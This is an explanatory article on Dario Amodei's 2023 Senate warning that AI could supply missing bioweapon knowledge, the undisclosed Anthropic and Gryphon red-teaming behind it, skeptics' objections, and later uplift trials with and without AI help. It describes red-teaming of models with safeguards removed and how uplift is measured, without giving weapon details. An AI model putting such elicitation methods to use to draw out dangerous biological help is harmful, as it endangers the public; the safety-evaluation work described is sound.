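# Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate warning on AI-enabled bioweapons and its skeptics

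## What Amodei told the Senate in July 2023

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might supply the specialist knowledge without which most people cannot make biological weapons. He based the forecast on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, but described its findings only in outline. Skeptics replied that there was not yet enough evidence that language models raise the risk of bioterrorism, and that no model can replace hands-on laboratory experience. The forecast period ended in July 2026.

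The hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", took place before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called these "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He wanted the hearing to lead to enforceable law. Amodei testified alongside two academics. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how to control machines more capable than people.

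Anthropic was then two years old. Amodei had founded it with his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023), and that July it released its chatbot Claude 2 to users in the United States. On the day of the hearing, Axios (2023) introduced him as the head of a company "known for being slow and careful". Google had a large stake in Anthropic. Hawley put the investment at $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. Amodei was therefore the only witness with a product to sell, as well as the only one with new findings about biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) addressed why anyone should build the technology if its risks are so severe. He argued that the benefits could be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and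 that good safety research needs access to the most powerful systems.

### From missing pieces to a forecast

In his written testimony, Amodei sorted AI risks by how soon they would arrive. He listed bias, privacy violations and misinformation as already present in 2023, and the loss of control over autonomous systems as further off. The medium-term risk, which he asked the senators to focus on most, was the misuse of systems that had become much better at science and engineering.

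Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require a high level of expertise, as well as knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. He called these steps the "missing pieces", and in his spoken statement he added that the difficulty of getting them was one of the things keeping people safe from attacks. Anthropic and its experts had tested whether the models of the day could supply any of them through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behavior or information from an AI system. The models could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all of them.

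The warning depends mostly on that extrapolation. In his written testimony, Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly as the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grows by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed doubles every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency about doubles each year. Multiplying the lowest rates gives nearly sixfold growth a year, and multiplying the highest gives twentyfold. Over two to three years, that is growth of about 30 to 8,000 times. Amodei did not do this calculation for the senators, and it would not have settled much, because growth in a model's inputs does not by itself determine when the model will master a particular kind of laboratory knowledge.

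He gave a more direct reason a week later, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that comparing the best models with their predecessors showed a trend on the missing pieces themselves. Models mostly could not supply them yet. Sometimes they could, and sometimes they made things up, which he described as "the thing that's keeping us safe". He had seen other abilities emerge this way, such as arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. He agreed when the host, Dwarkesh Patel, described a model going from one correct answer in a hundred to one in ten, but he gave no such figures for biology.

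Amodei also loosened his definition of a missing piece in the podcast interview. He had described it to the Senate as knowledge that is absent from textbooks, but he now included knowledge that is "scattered across a bunch of textbooks" along with implicit knowledge that no textbook contains. The difference matters for any later test because a patient reader with a good library could in principle assemble the scattered knowledge, so a model that supplies it mainly saves time and effort. Reading could not provide the implicit knowledge.

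### Several wordings of one warning

Amodei worded the forecast in several ways that summer, and the differences affect its meaning. In his written testimony, the substantial risk exists "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Guardrails and mitigations, or safeguards, are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits a developer uses to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. His opening statement follows the written passage almost word for word but drops this condition. It also ends more firmly. He wrote that the result "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack, but in the opening statement he spoke of AI systems "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

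Amodei may have made the omission only to save time. A few sentences later he mentioned the mitigations that Anthropic had built into its own models. Under questioning, his wording became stronger again. In an answer about countermeasures he spoke of biological risks that are "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than "substantial risk". When Hawley asked each witness near the end what Congress should do first, Amodei named the years "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". Without something in place by then to restrain what people can do with AI systems, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time". He was now using the years both as an estimate of when the danger would arrive and as a deadline for lawmakers, and he had restored the condition about safeguards. On the podcast he said he would not put the chance at 100 percent and that "It could be 50-50."

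The prepared text is the fairest version to hold him to, since he had time to weigh it. Its forecast of two to three years from the hearing covers July 2025 to July 2026. When Amodei returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast about three years after his first interview, he said the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was speaking of AI in general, but that margin is wider than the one-year forecast period.

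The condition about safeguards makes the forecast harder to score. The written version concerns what a model could do without its safeguards, so a commercial chatbot's refusal to help doesn't count against it. A few years without an attack wouldn't settle the matter on their own either, because either effective safeguards or an exaggerated danger could explain them.

### What would count as the warning coming true

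Listeners could take at least three different predictions from the testimony. Amodei made two of them.

| Reading | Did Amodei assert it? | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models can supply the missing knowledge | Yes, as a "substantial risk" in the absence of safeguards | Expert tests of what models know and how reliably they give it |
| More people could therefore carry out an attack | Yes, as something that "could" follow | Experiments that compare people with and without AI help |
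| An attack happens | No | The record of actual incidents |

The claim that a model's knowledge would make more people capable of a biological attack assumes that the model provides uplift. Researchers use this term for how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. Amodei did not use the word at the hearing. Even when a model has the right answer, a novice can fail because they lack materials or hands-on skill, or because they cannot tell the right answer from a confident wrong one. High scores on expert questions are evidence that a model has the knowledge, but they leave open whether it provides uplift.

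An attack also requires somebody who wants to carry one out, and Amodei gave no probability for that. He did not predict an attack when he wrote of "technical capability" or when he called on Congress to act before the danger arrived. The absence of an AI-enabled biological attack by July 2026 would not refute what he told the Senate, though it would refute the prediction that some of his audience heard.

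### What he asked Congress to do

One of Amodei's three requests was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from the equipment that makes semiconductors, through the chips, to the finished models on company servers, which a thief could copy. When Hawley asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips, Amodei said it would likely take five to seven years to move factories to the United States and two to three for the "very scary applications" to arrive.

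Amodei's second request was mandatory testing and auditing of AI models. He compared them to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed. He wanted new models to have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. The tests should prioritize national security risks, such as the misuse of biology, and outside parties and government experts should run some of them. Some companies had already agreed to testing under the White House commitments, but those were voluntary. Amodei accepted in writing that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. He had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones wider powers, as long as it happened fast.

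His third request addressed a weakness in the second, which was that the science of testing AI systems was at an early stage and developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behavior before releasing it widely. He asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and for a proposed National AI Research Resource that would let more researchers study the risks. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

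Nearly three years later, Anthropic still wanted testing to be mandatory. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, the company proposed that Congress require developers of the most advanced models to test them, publish summaries of the results and engage at least one independent evaluator, with rising penalties for repeated violations. Amodei again drew the comparison with cars and aviation. Anthropic's policy framework also calls for public investment to make biological attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, regardless of where the capability comes from.

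Blumenthal also raised what he called open source AI, citing Meta's LLaMA models. The more exact term is open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. Bengio had already urged governments to stop further releases of large open-weight models. Amodei was more guarded. He said that open source is good for most of science, that small and medium models pose little danger, and that even for the open models released so far "the risks are relatively limited". But he worried about where the trend was heading, which he called "a very dangerous path". A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it can do none of these once the parameters are public.

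Amodei's forecast of two to three years was for "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, and most of those had safeguards controlled by their developers. An open-weight model of the same ability would remove much of that protection for everyone at once, however careful Anthropic and its closest competitors had been. He did not say when he expected open-weight models to reach that level.

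### How the witnesses, the senators and the press took it

Both professors shared the concern. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wrote that AI would put dangerous capabilities within reach of "a much broader swath of non-experts and malicious actors". Nine days later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a federal advisory committee to expect direct threats to national security from misuse within one to three years. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) wrote that systems that give guidance on biological or chemical weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", and he proposed compulsory recalls. Both men relied on published work by other researchers, and their main subject was the loss of control over AI. Their statements lent credibility to Amodei's warning but included no check of Anthropic's results.

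Blumenthal had read the written testimony beforehand, and he shortened the forecast in his opening remarks, saying that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that it might be less. Hawley cared more about the power of large technology companies, and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn asked mostly about elections, fraud, privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Nobody asked Amodei what the study had measured, although he had offered a private briefing to any senator. Blumenthal came closest when he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. The press release his office issued the next day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, covers elections, rogue AI and open models but omits the bioweapons forecast.

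Reporters gave the warning much more emphasis. Bartz's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, for Reuters, kept the important qualification that AI could not yet help to build a bioweapon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) gave due attention to the policy requests. Other reports hedged less. The Washington Times (2023) reported Anthropic as warning that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". Kasperowicz's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (2023), for Fox News, said AI could be a few years from giving bad actors the capacity for attacks. That is close to what Amodei had said aloud and stronger than what he had written. A Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald also noted skeptics' view that hyping AI's potential could help companies sell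 it.

In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) raised a more specific objection. Its reporter found too little evidence that language models raise the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with an ordinary search engine. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University scholar who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programs, argued that AI cannot replicate tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Amodei had included implicit knowledge in what he said models were beginning to supply.

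## The undisclosed expert testing behind the warning

Anthropic published a little more about the study the day after the hearing, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company and its experts had spent more than 150 hours red-teaming its model. They used a private interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic runs on its public products, so their results are better evidence of what the model knew than of what a customer could get out of it. They began by working out which information is dangerous, how somebody would have to combine it, how accurate the answers would need to be, and how often the model would need to get them right.

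The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. It did so infrequently in most of the areas studied and more often in others, which Anthropic did not name. Larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone, and complete tasks they could not do without the model. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

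That conclusion compares a model with the internet, but Anthropic had apparently not tested one against the other. Near the end of the post, the company listed measuring a model's speedup against a search engine as a "very important experiment" for the future. The claim that the effects were small but real was therefore a judgment by people who had seen the answers.

Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that Anthropic had hired for the testing, gave a fuller account of the method in December 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum on AI that his team had written several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge along the whole technical path to a biological weapon. The team asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers vary between tries. The models often made mistakes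 or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions nearly always.

The team also worked with the developers to test versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. It asked these versions more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and they did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote of frontier models in the plural, and Gryphon was working with several developers by then, so some of his results may concern models other than Anthropic's Claude.

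### What stayed private, and who heard it

Neither Anthropic nor Gryphon published the questions, the scores, the grading rules or the level of accuracy they would have considered dangerous. The red-teaming also had no comparison group working from the internet alone. Casagrande acknowledged that it therefore could not establish whether the knowledge was enough by itself, or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine "or even a library". Gryphon had since helped the research organization RAND with a small experiment that included a comparison group, but he still called the lack of large experiments of that kind "a major shortcoming of our work so far".

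Anthropic declined to comment further when Semafor asked about the findings that November. It has since published much more about its biological testing. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), for example, covers trials with an internet-only control group. But those trials used later models, and the post does not include the 2023 questions or scores. Neither Anthropic nor Gryphon seems to have released them elsewhere.

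Anthropic told some people more than it told the public. Amodei wrote that the company had briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". It was also briefing other AI developers and piloting a process for telling them about risks and remedies.

According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), Casagrande brought a box of test tubes to a White House briefing. They held the unassembled ingredients of a potential pandemic, which a chatbot had helped to specify. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes what appears to be the same box. The biologist Kevin Esvelt had prepared it with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a colleague took it to the meeting. If it was the same box, the demonstration was separate from the Claude testing. It would also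 be weak evidence about what a novice could do, because Esvelt is an expert who could tell good instructions from bad.

### Right at least once, or right at every step

Casagrande's finding that models answered almost every question accurately "at least sometimes" is compatible with a wide range of performance. Suppose a model gets a question right 20 percent of the time. Its chance of at least one right answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, so it could roughly fit Casagrande's description even though most of its answers were wrong.

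Making a weapon takes a series of steps, and a wrong answer at any of them may spoil the rest. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model is right 90 percent of the time at each of ten steps, that its errors are independent, and that nobody catches them. It would get all ten steps right 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the time. Anthropic made the same point when it wrote that causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information strung together.

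| Chance that any one answer is right | At least one right answer in ten tries at one question | Right on the first try at all ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 89% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

Casagrande's "at least sometimes" corresponds to the middle column, while Amodei's forecast that models would fill in "all the missing pieces" is closer to the last one. Real projects would not follow the table exactly. Someone with training would notice many wrong answers, and failed experiments would expose others. A novice, whom Amodei was more worried about, would catch fewer. But Amodei also said that people can already find some of the steps on Google. If only three of the ten steps were missing, a model with 90 percent accuracy would supply all three 73 percent of the time.

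The last column also partly supports Amodei's sense of urgency. Going from 90 to 99 percent on each answer raises the chance of getting the whole set right from 35 to 90 percent, while the same improvement in a weak model would change almost nothing. A model could remain a poor guide to the whole process for years and then become a good one fairly quickly. Without the 2023 scores, outsiders cannot tell how close the models were to that point.

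### Why the trend did not supply a date

Amodei told the senators in writing that AI progress "is predictable and driven by some simple underlying factors". But his own growth rates for chips and algorithms left the inputs very uncertain, since the highest estimate for three years is about 250 times the lowest for two. He also didn't tell the senators how accuracy on the missing pieces rises as the inputs grow, or how much accuracy is enough, both of which he would have needed to know to predict a date.

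Amodei was more careful on Patel's podcast that summer. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked him whether developers can foresee when an ability will emerge. Amodei said they can predict very well a model's average error in guessing the next piece of text, but "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict", and he compared them to the weather on a particular day. Knowing how to rescue a failing laboratory procedure is one such ability.

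He did describe a way to anticipate such an ability. Before a model can add, the probability it gives to the right answer may rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in 1,000. Gryphon's test of earlier versions could detect that sort of change. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries will fail ten tries in a row 99 percent of the time and appear unable to do the task, but in 10,000 tries it should be right about ten times.

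The earlier-version test is better evidence for the forecast than anything about chips, because it concerns the knowledge itself. But it covered a year at most, and Amodei was projecting two or three years ahead. Suppose accuracy had risen from 10 to 20 percent over the previous year. It would reach 50 percent after three more years if it kept gaining ten points a year, or 80 percent after two if it kept doubling. Casagrande reported only that the earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer, which is consistent with either path or with a rise that soon levels off.

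Casagrande allowed for an earlier date than Amodei did. If his team had done the study a year earlier, he wrote, it would probably have found a low risk, because the models of the time did not understand scientific concepts. If it had waited a year, models that "could truly aid misuse" might already have been available. He expected the errors to become less of a problem in the next generation of models, possibly in 2024. Casagrande thought the danger might be one year away and Amodei put it two to three years away, though both had access to the same testing, which suggests that the date depended heavily on judgment.

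### 1a3orn's objection

The most detailed public criticism came from the pseudonymous technology blogger 1a3orn (2023), whose *Propaganda or Science* traced the biological citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The policy paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, and it cited both Anthropic's post and a news report of Amodei's testimony. 1a3orn quoted the testimony at length and judged it by the same two principles as the other sources.

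The principle of substitution requires evidence that a model can or will provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder achieves nothing, because an encyclopedia explains it too. The blocker principle requires evidence that the missing information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If knowledge accounts for 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model can remove only that 0.1 percent.

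After reading Anthropic's account, 1a3orn still wanted to know how small "small" was, whether a bad actor who already had textbooks and journal subscriptions would gain anything, and whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online. 1a3orn concluded that the post and the testimony were "more than zero evidence" about future open-weight models, and the best evidence the policy paper cited. But 1a3orn thought a government should not make policy on that basis, any more than on the word of an acquaintance who seems smart.

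Amodei did not dispute the principle of substitution. He told Patel that the scary things people get from models are often things they could Google, and that he was "not particularly worried about that". His definition of a missing piece was meant to exclude such things, and the disagreement was over whether Anthropic had succeeded. Only the unpublished questions could settle that. His answer on the blocker principle was weaker, because he did not estimate how much of the difficulty of making a weapon comes from missing knowledge. Gryphon later held workshops for Anthropic in which more than 20 experts discussed the knowledge barriers that prevent misuse, but the workshops gathered expert opinion and did not measure those barriers.

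Few other critics addressed the testimony itself. Semafor's reporter, Louise Matsakis, mentioned it alongside similar warnings from OpenAI and RAND, but her doubts and the comments of the scientists she interviewed were about AI and bioterrorism in general. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that nobody can predict how a new pathogen would interact with human populations. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the scholar who stressed tacit knowledge, complained that people project new technologies forward as though their development were "linear and straightforward". Her remark closely fits Amodei's "straightforward extrapolation", but it was about technology forecasts in general.

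### The replies, and the problem of secret evidence

Several readers replied to 1a3orn that the warnings concerned future models and that nobody serious was calling the models of 2023 dangerous. The policy paper had a footnote to the same effect. 1a3orn had also criticized an experiment for lacking a control group, and one of its authors, who worked at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, conceded in a reply that a group using only Google would have made the work considerably more rigorous. But the author argued that a language model is useful as a cheap expert tutor even when the facts are already public. The author asked whether the skeptics would bet that such models will have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years, and said that if not, they needed to explain why weapons would be different. 1a3orn answered that a tool that speeds up all laboratory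 work, as Excel does, would probably be good for the world on balance.

The point about future models helps Amodei more than it helps SecureBio, because he had told the senators that current models were incomplete and unreliable. The earlier-version test, which Casagrande described about a month after the essay appeared, also gave some support to the claim of a trend. But it did not resolve the objection about substitution, because a model's score on expert questions can rise every year without showing how much more the model offers than a search engine.

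Another defense was that the evidence was an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. A second SecureBio employee argued in the discussion of the essay that people who work on biological risk hold their views partly because of information they think is dangerous to share, but admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn agreed that this was a real difficulty, but replied that an organization seeking laws based on secret information has to meet a higher standard than usual, by setting out its reasoning clearly, saying what would prove it wrong, and paying trusted people who disagree with it to work on the question.

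Secrecy also hampered the argument over the blocker principle. The first SecureBio author believed materials and equipment were a smaller obstacle than critics assumed, but declined to explain why in detail on a public forum.

Information hazards justify withholding some of Anthropic's results better than others. There is a strong case for keeping the questions private, because they amount to a list of what a weapon maker needs to know. An average score, an error rate or a description of the grading would reveal much less. Casagrande disclosed the number of questions and repeats, which gave outsiders some information about the method without showing them how to do harm. Even a score carries some risk, since a high one might encourage a malicious reader to try the model. The Star reports that Esvelt and other scientists fear that news coverage could give bad actors a road map, but hope that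 scrutiny will push companies to make their products safer.

Anthropic could also have let outside experts examine the full results in confidence. The officials it briefed could react to its findings, but no public record indicates that any of them repeated the tests. Anthropic said it wanted more third parties to carry out impartial national security evaluations in future.

### The charge of commercial motive

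The skeptics' charge of hype had some basis, since Anthropic had a financial interest in its models seeming powerful. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* noted that the company relied on Google's money and data centers. Gryphon also had an interest, since Anthropic was its client. The main reply is that Amodei was asking for compulsory tests that could have delayed his own products, and that Casagrande volunteered the chief weakness of his study. A motive to exaggerate justifies asking for the data, but it does not show that the claim was false.

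Much of the research the policy paper relied on came from groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about AI risk. 1a3orn also suspected that it was paying for footnotes to support a ban on open models. An employee of another group it funds replied that grantees generally choose their own projects. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited on the skeptical side.

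Patel confronted Amodei with the charge of hype. In 2019, while working at OpenAI, Amodei had co-written the announcement that the company would hold back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Patel called that fear laughable in hindsight. Amodei answered that OpenAI had presented the decision as an experiment in being careful while the dangers were still unclear, and that developers had "enormously more evidence now" of abilities appearing suddenly. He accepted that people judge such a warning partly by whether the organization behind it has a reputation for hype.

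## Experiments comparing people with and without AI help

An experiment with a comparison group can measure how much a model helps people beyond what the internet already offers, which the red-teaming of 2023 could not. Researchers randomly assign some people to use a model and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able on average, so a large enough gap in their results is probably due to the model. In small groups, though, one or two unusually capable people can produce a gap by themselves.

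Comparing people with and without AI help directly tests the skeptics' substitution principle. It tests their blocker principle only if participants have to do the part that is supposed to be hard. Most early experiments asked participants to write plans or answer questions, which costs far less than putting them in a laboratory.

### The planning studies of 2024

RAND ran its experiment with the models available in the summer of Amodei's testimony. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the main comparison, in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two unnamed language models. Eight experts scored the plans from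 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two scores into a viability score.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. None of the 12 plans was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack.

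Casagrande had written to the Senate forum a month earlier that teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better", while the scientific side was not significantly different. But in the final report, the operational scores were 0.88 points higher with one model (p = 0.14) and 0.25 points lower with the other (p = 0.56). The biological scores were lower with both models. None of these differences met the usual standard for significance, p below 0.05.

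Neither RAND nor Casagrande seems to have explained the discrepancy in public. Casagrande called his finding preliminary because there were so few teams. He may have been using scores from before the experts met to discuss the plans and revise their marks, or he may have meant only the better of the two models. The final figures are safer to rely on, and they offer only weak evidence of an operational advantage, from four teams.

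The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. The teams' scores also varied widely for reasons unrelated to AI. An extra team with long experience of language models got the highest score, 5.24, but mainly by reading the academic literature carefully. Fewer experts scored its plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other scores. Two extra teams that knew little about either biology or language models came last and third from last, even though they had a model's help.

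RAND also left the models' safeguards on. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The experiment was therefore a reasonable test of the AI products available in 2023 but a weak test of Amodei's written forecast, which was about models without effective safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), from the same month, describes a larger study. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and its GPT-4 model. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, which Gryphon designed to cover the stages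 of making and using a biological weapon. The graders did not know who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. On two of the five tasks, the students with GPT-4 did as well as the biologists without it. Only the biologists had the version without refusals, so their larger average gain isn't good evidence that AI helps experts more than beginners.

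Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that critics objected to OpenAI's use of a statistical correction, without which the results would have counted as significant. Such corrections set a stricter standard, usually because a researcher who makes many comparisons will find a few large differences by luck. A stricter standard is sensible when the main worry is a false alarm, but less clearly right when the worry is missing a real danger. OpenAI itself warned against judging risk by statistical significance alone. Walsh thought both organizations had overstated their conclusions, since they had measured planning and access to information but not anyone's ability to make a weapon.

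In December 2024, Peppin and co-authors reviewed the literature and found no immediate risk from the models available then. The two experiments fit that conclusion, but they were too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI help, and they provided no evidence about later models.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic began publishing results from its own comparisons in 2025. Its March report, *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, describes small trials in which employees and outside participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Novices who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the company's newest model, did somewhat better than those without a model. But even the best plan made with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

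Two months later Anthropic reported a similar trial with two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, either with basic internet resources alone or with a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, each give or take 11 to 13 percentage points. Anthropic divided each score by the internet-only score to get an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift on the same grading scheme was 1.53 times.

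All the participants still made critical errors, and one such error can ruin a plan that scores 63 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but much weaker evidence that it brought any of them close to a workable one.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research institute Epoch AI, questioned these numbers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Five times the internet-only score of 25 percent is 125 percent, so if scores cannot exceed 100 percent, no model could have reached the upper threshold. The lower threshold makes more sense, since it corresponds to a score of 70 percent. Opus 4's 63 percent was within the margin of error of that score. Anthropic treated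 the result as too close to rule out the danger, and it contributed to the company's decision to adopt stricter ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic later presented the trial as an important update to RAND's finding, arguing that the models had improved substantially since 2023. The models had improved, but the two experiments also differed in their participants, grading and, above all, safeguards. Some of the apparent progress must come from using a model that no longer refused to answer. The rise from 1.53 to 2.53 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 is a cleaner comparison, although it also relies on small groups.

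### Tacit knowledge and the laboratory trial

Written plans do not settle the objection about tacit knowledge, and the strength of that objection depends on the kind of knowledge involved. One kind is physical skill, such as steady hands or the ability to see when a reaction is ready, which Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge. The other kind, which Anthropic calls received wisdom, is the parts of a procedure that experienced scientists know but leave out of the written version.

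A language model has a better chance of supplying some kinds of tacit knowledge than others. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published by the news site Transformer, SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting suggested that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. According to Götting, a model can hold that many facts without such experience.

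Anthropic ran a first laboratory test in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The test showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. That could mean that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than skeptics think, or that the tasks were too easy to show whether it is.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, describe a much larger trial from the summer of 2025 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to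 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked on five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both figures were far below expectations.

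| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if AI tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and tripling them would raise it to about 17 percent. The trial is fairly strong evidence against the jump to 40 percent that the researchers had planned for, but it cannot exclude a doubling of the odds.

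Other results from the trial slightly favor AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a task about keeping cells alive, which 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group completed (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, they found that 21 of the steps were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. After seeing the data, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and analyses chosen after the fact are weaker evidence than the one the researchers registered in advance.

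The trial gives mixed support to the tacit-knowledge objection. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as one would expect if they needed to watch somebody do the work. The AI users also became less confident between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping. But the researchers had expected the cell task to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, and more than half of the internet group managed it alone. On another core task, the models often gave wrong technical details, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group did. The obstacle in that task was a lack of accurate information, which a better model might supply.

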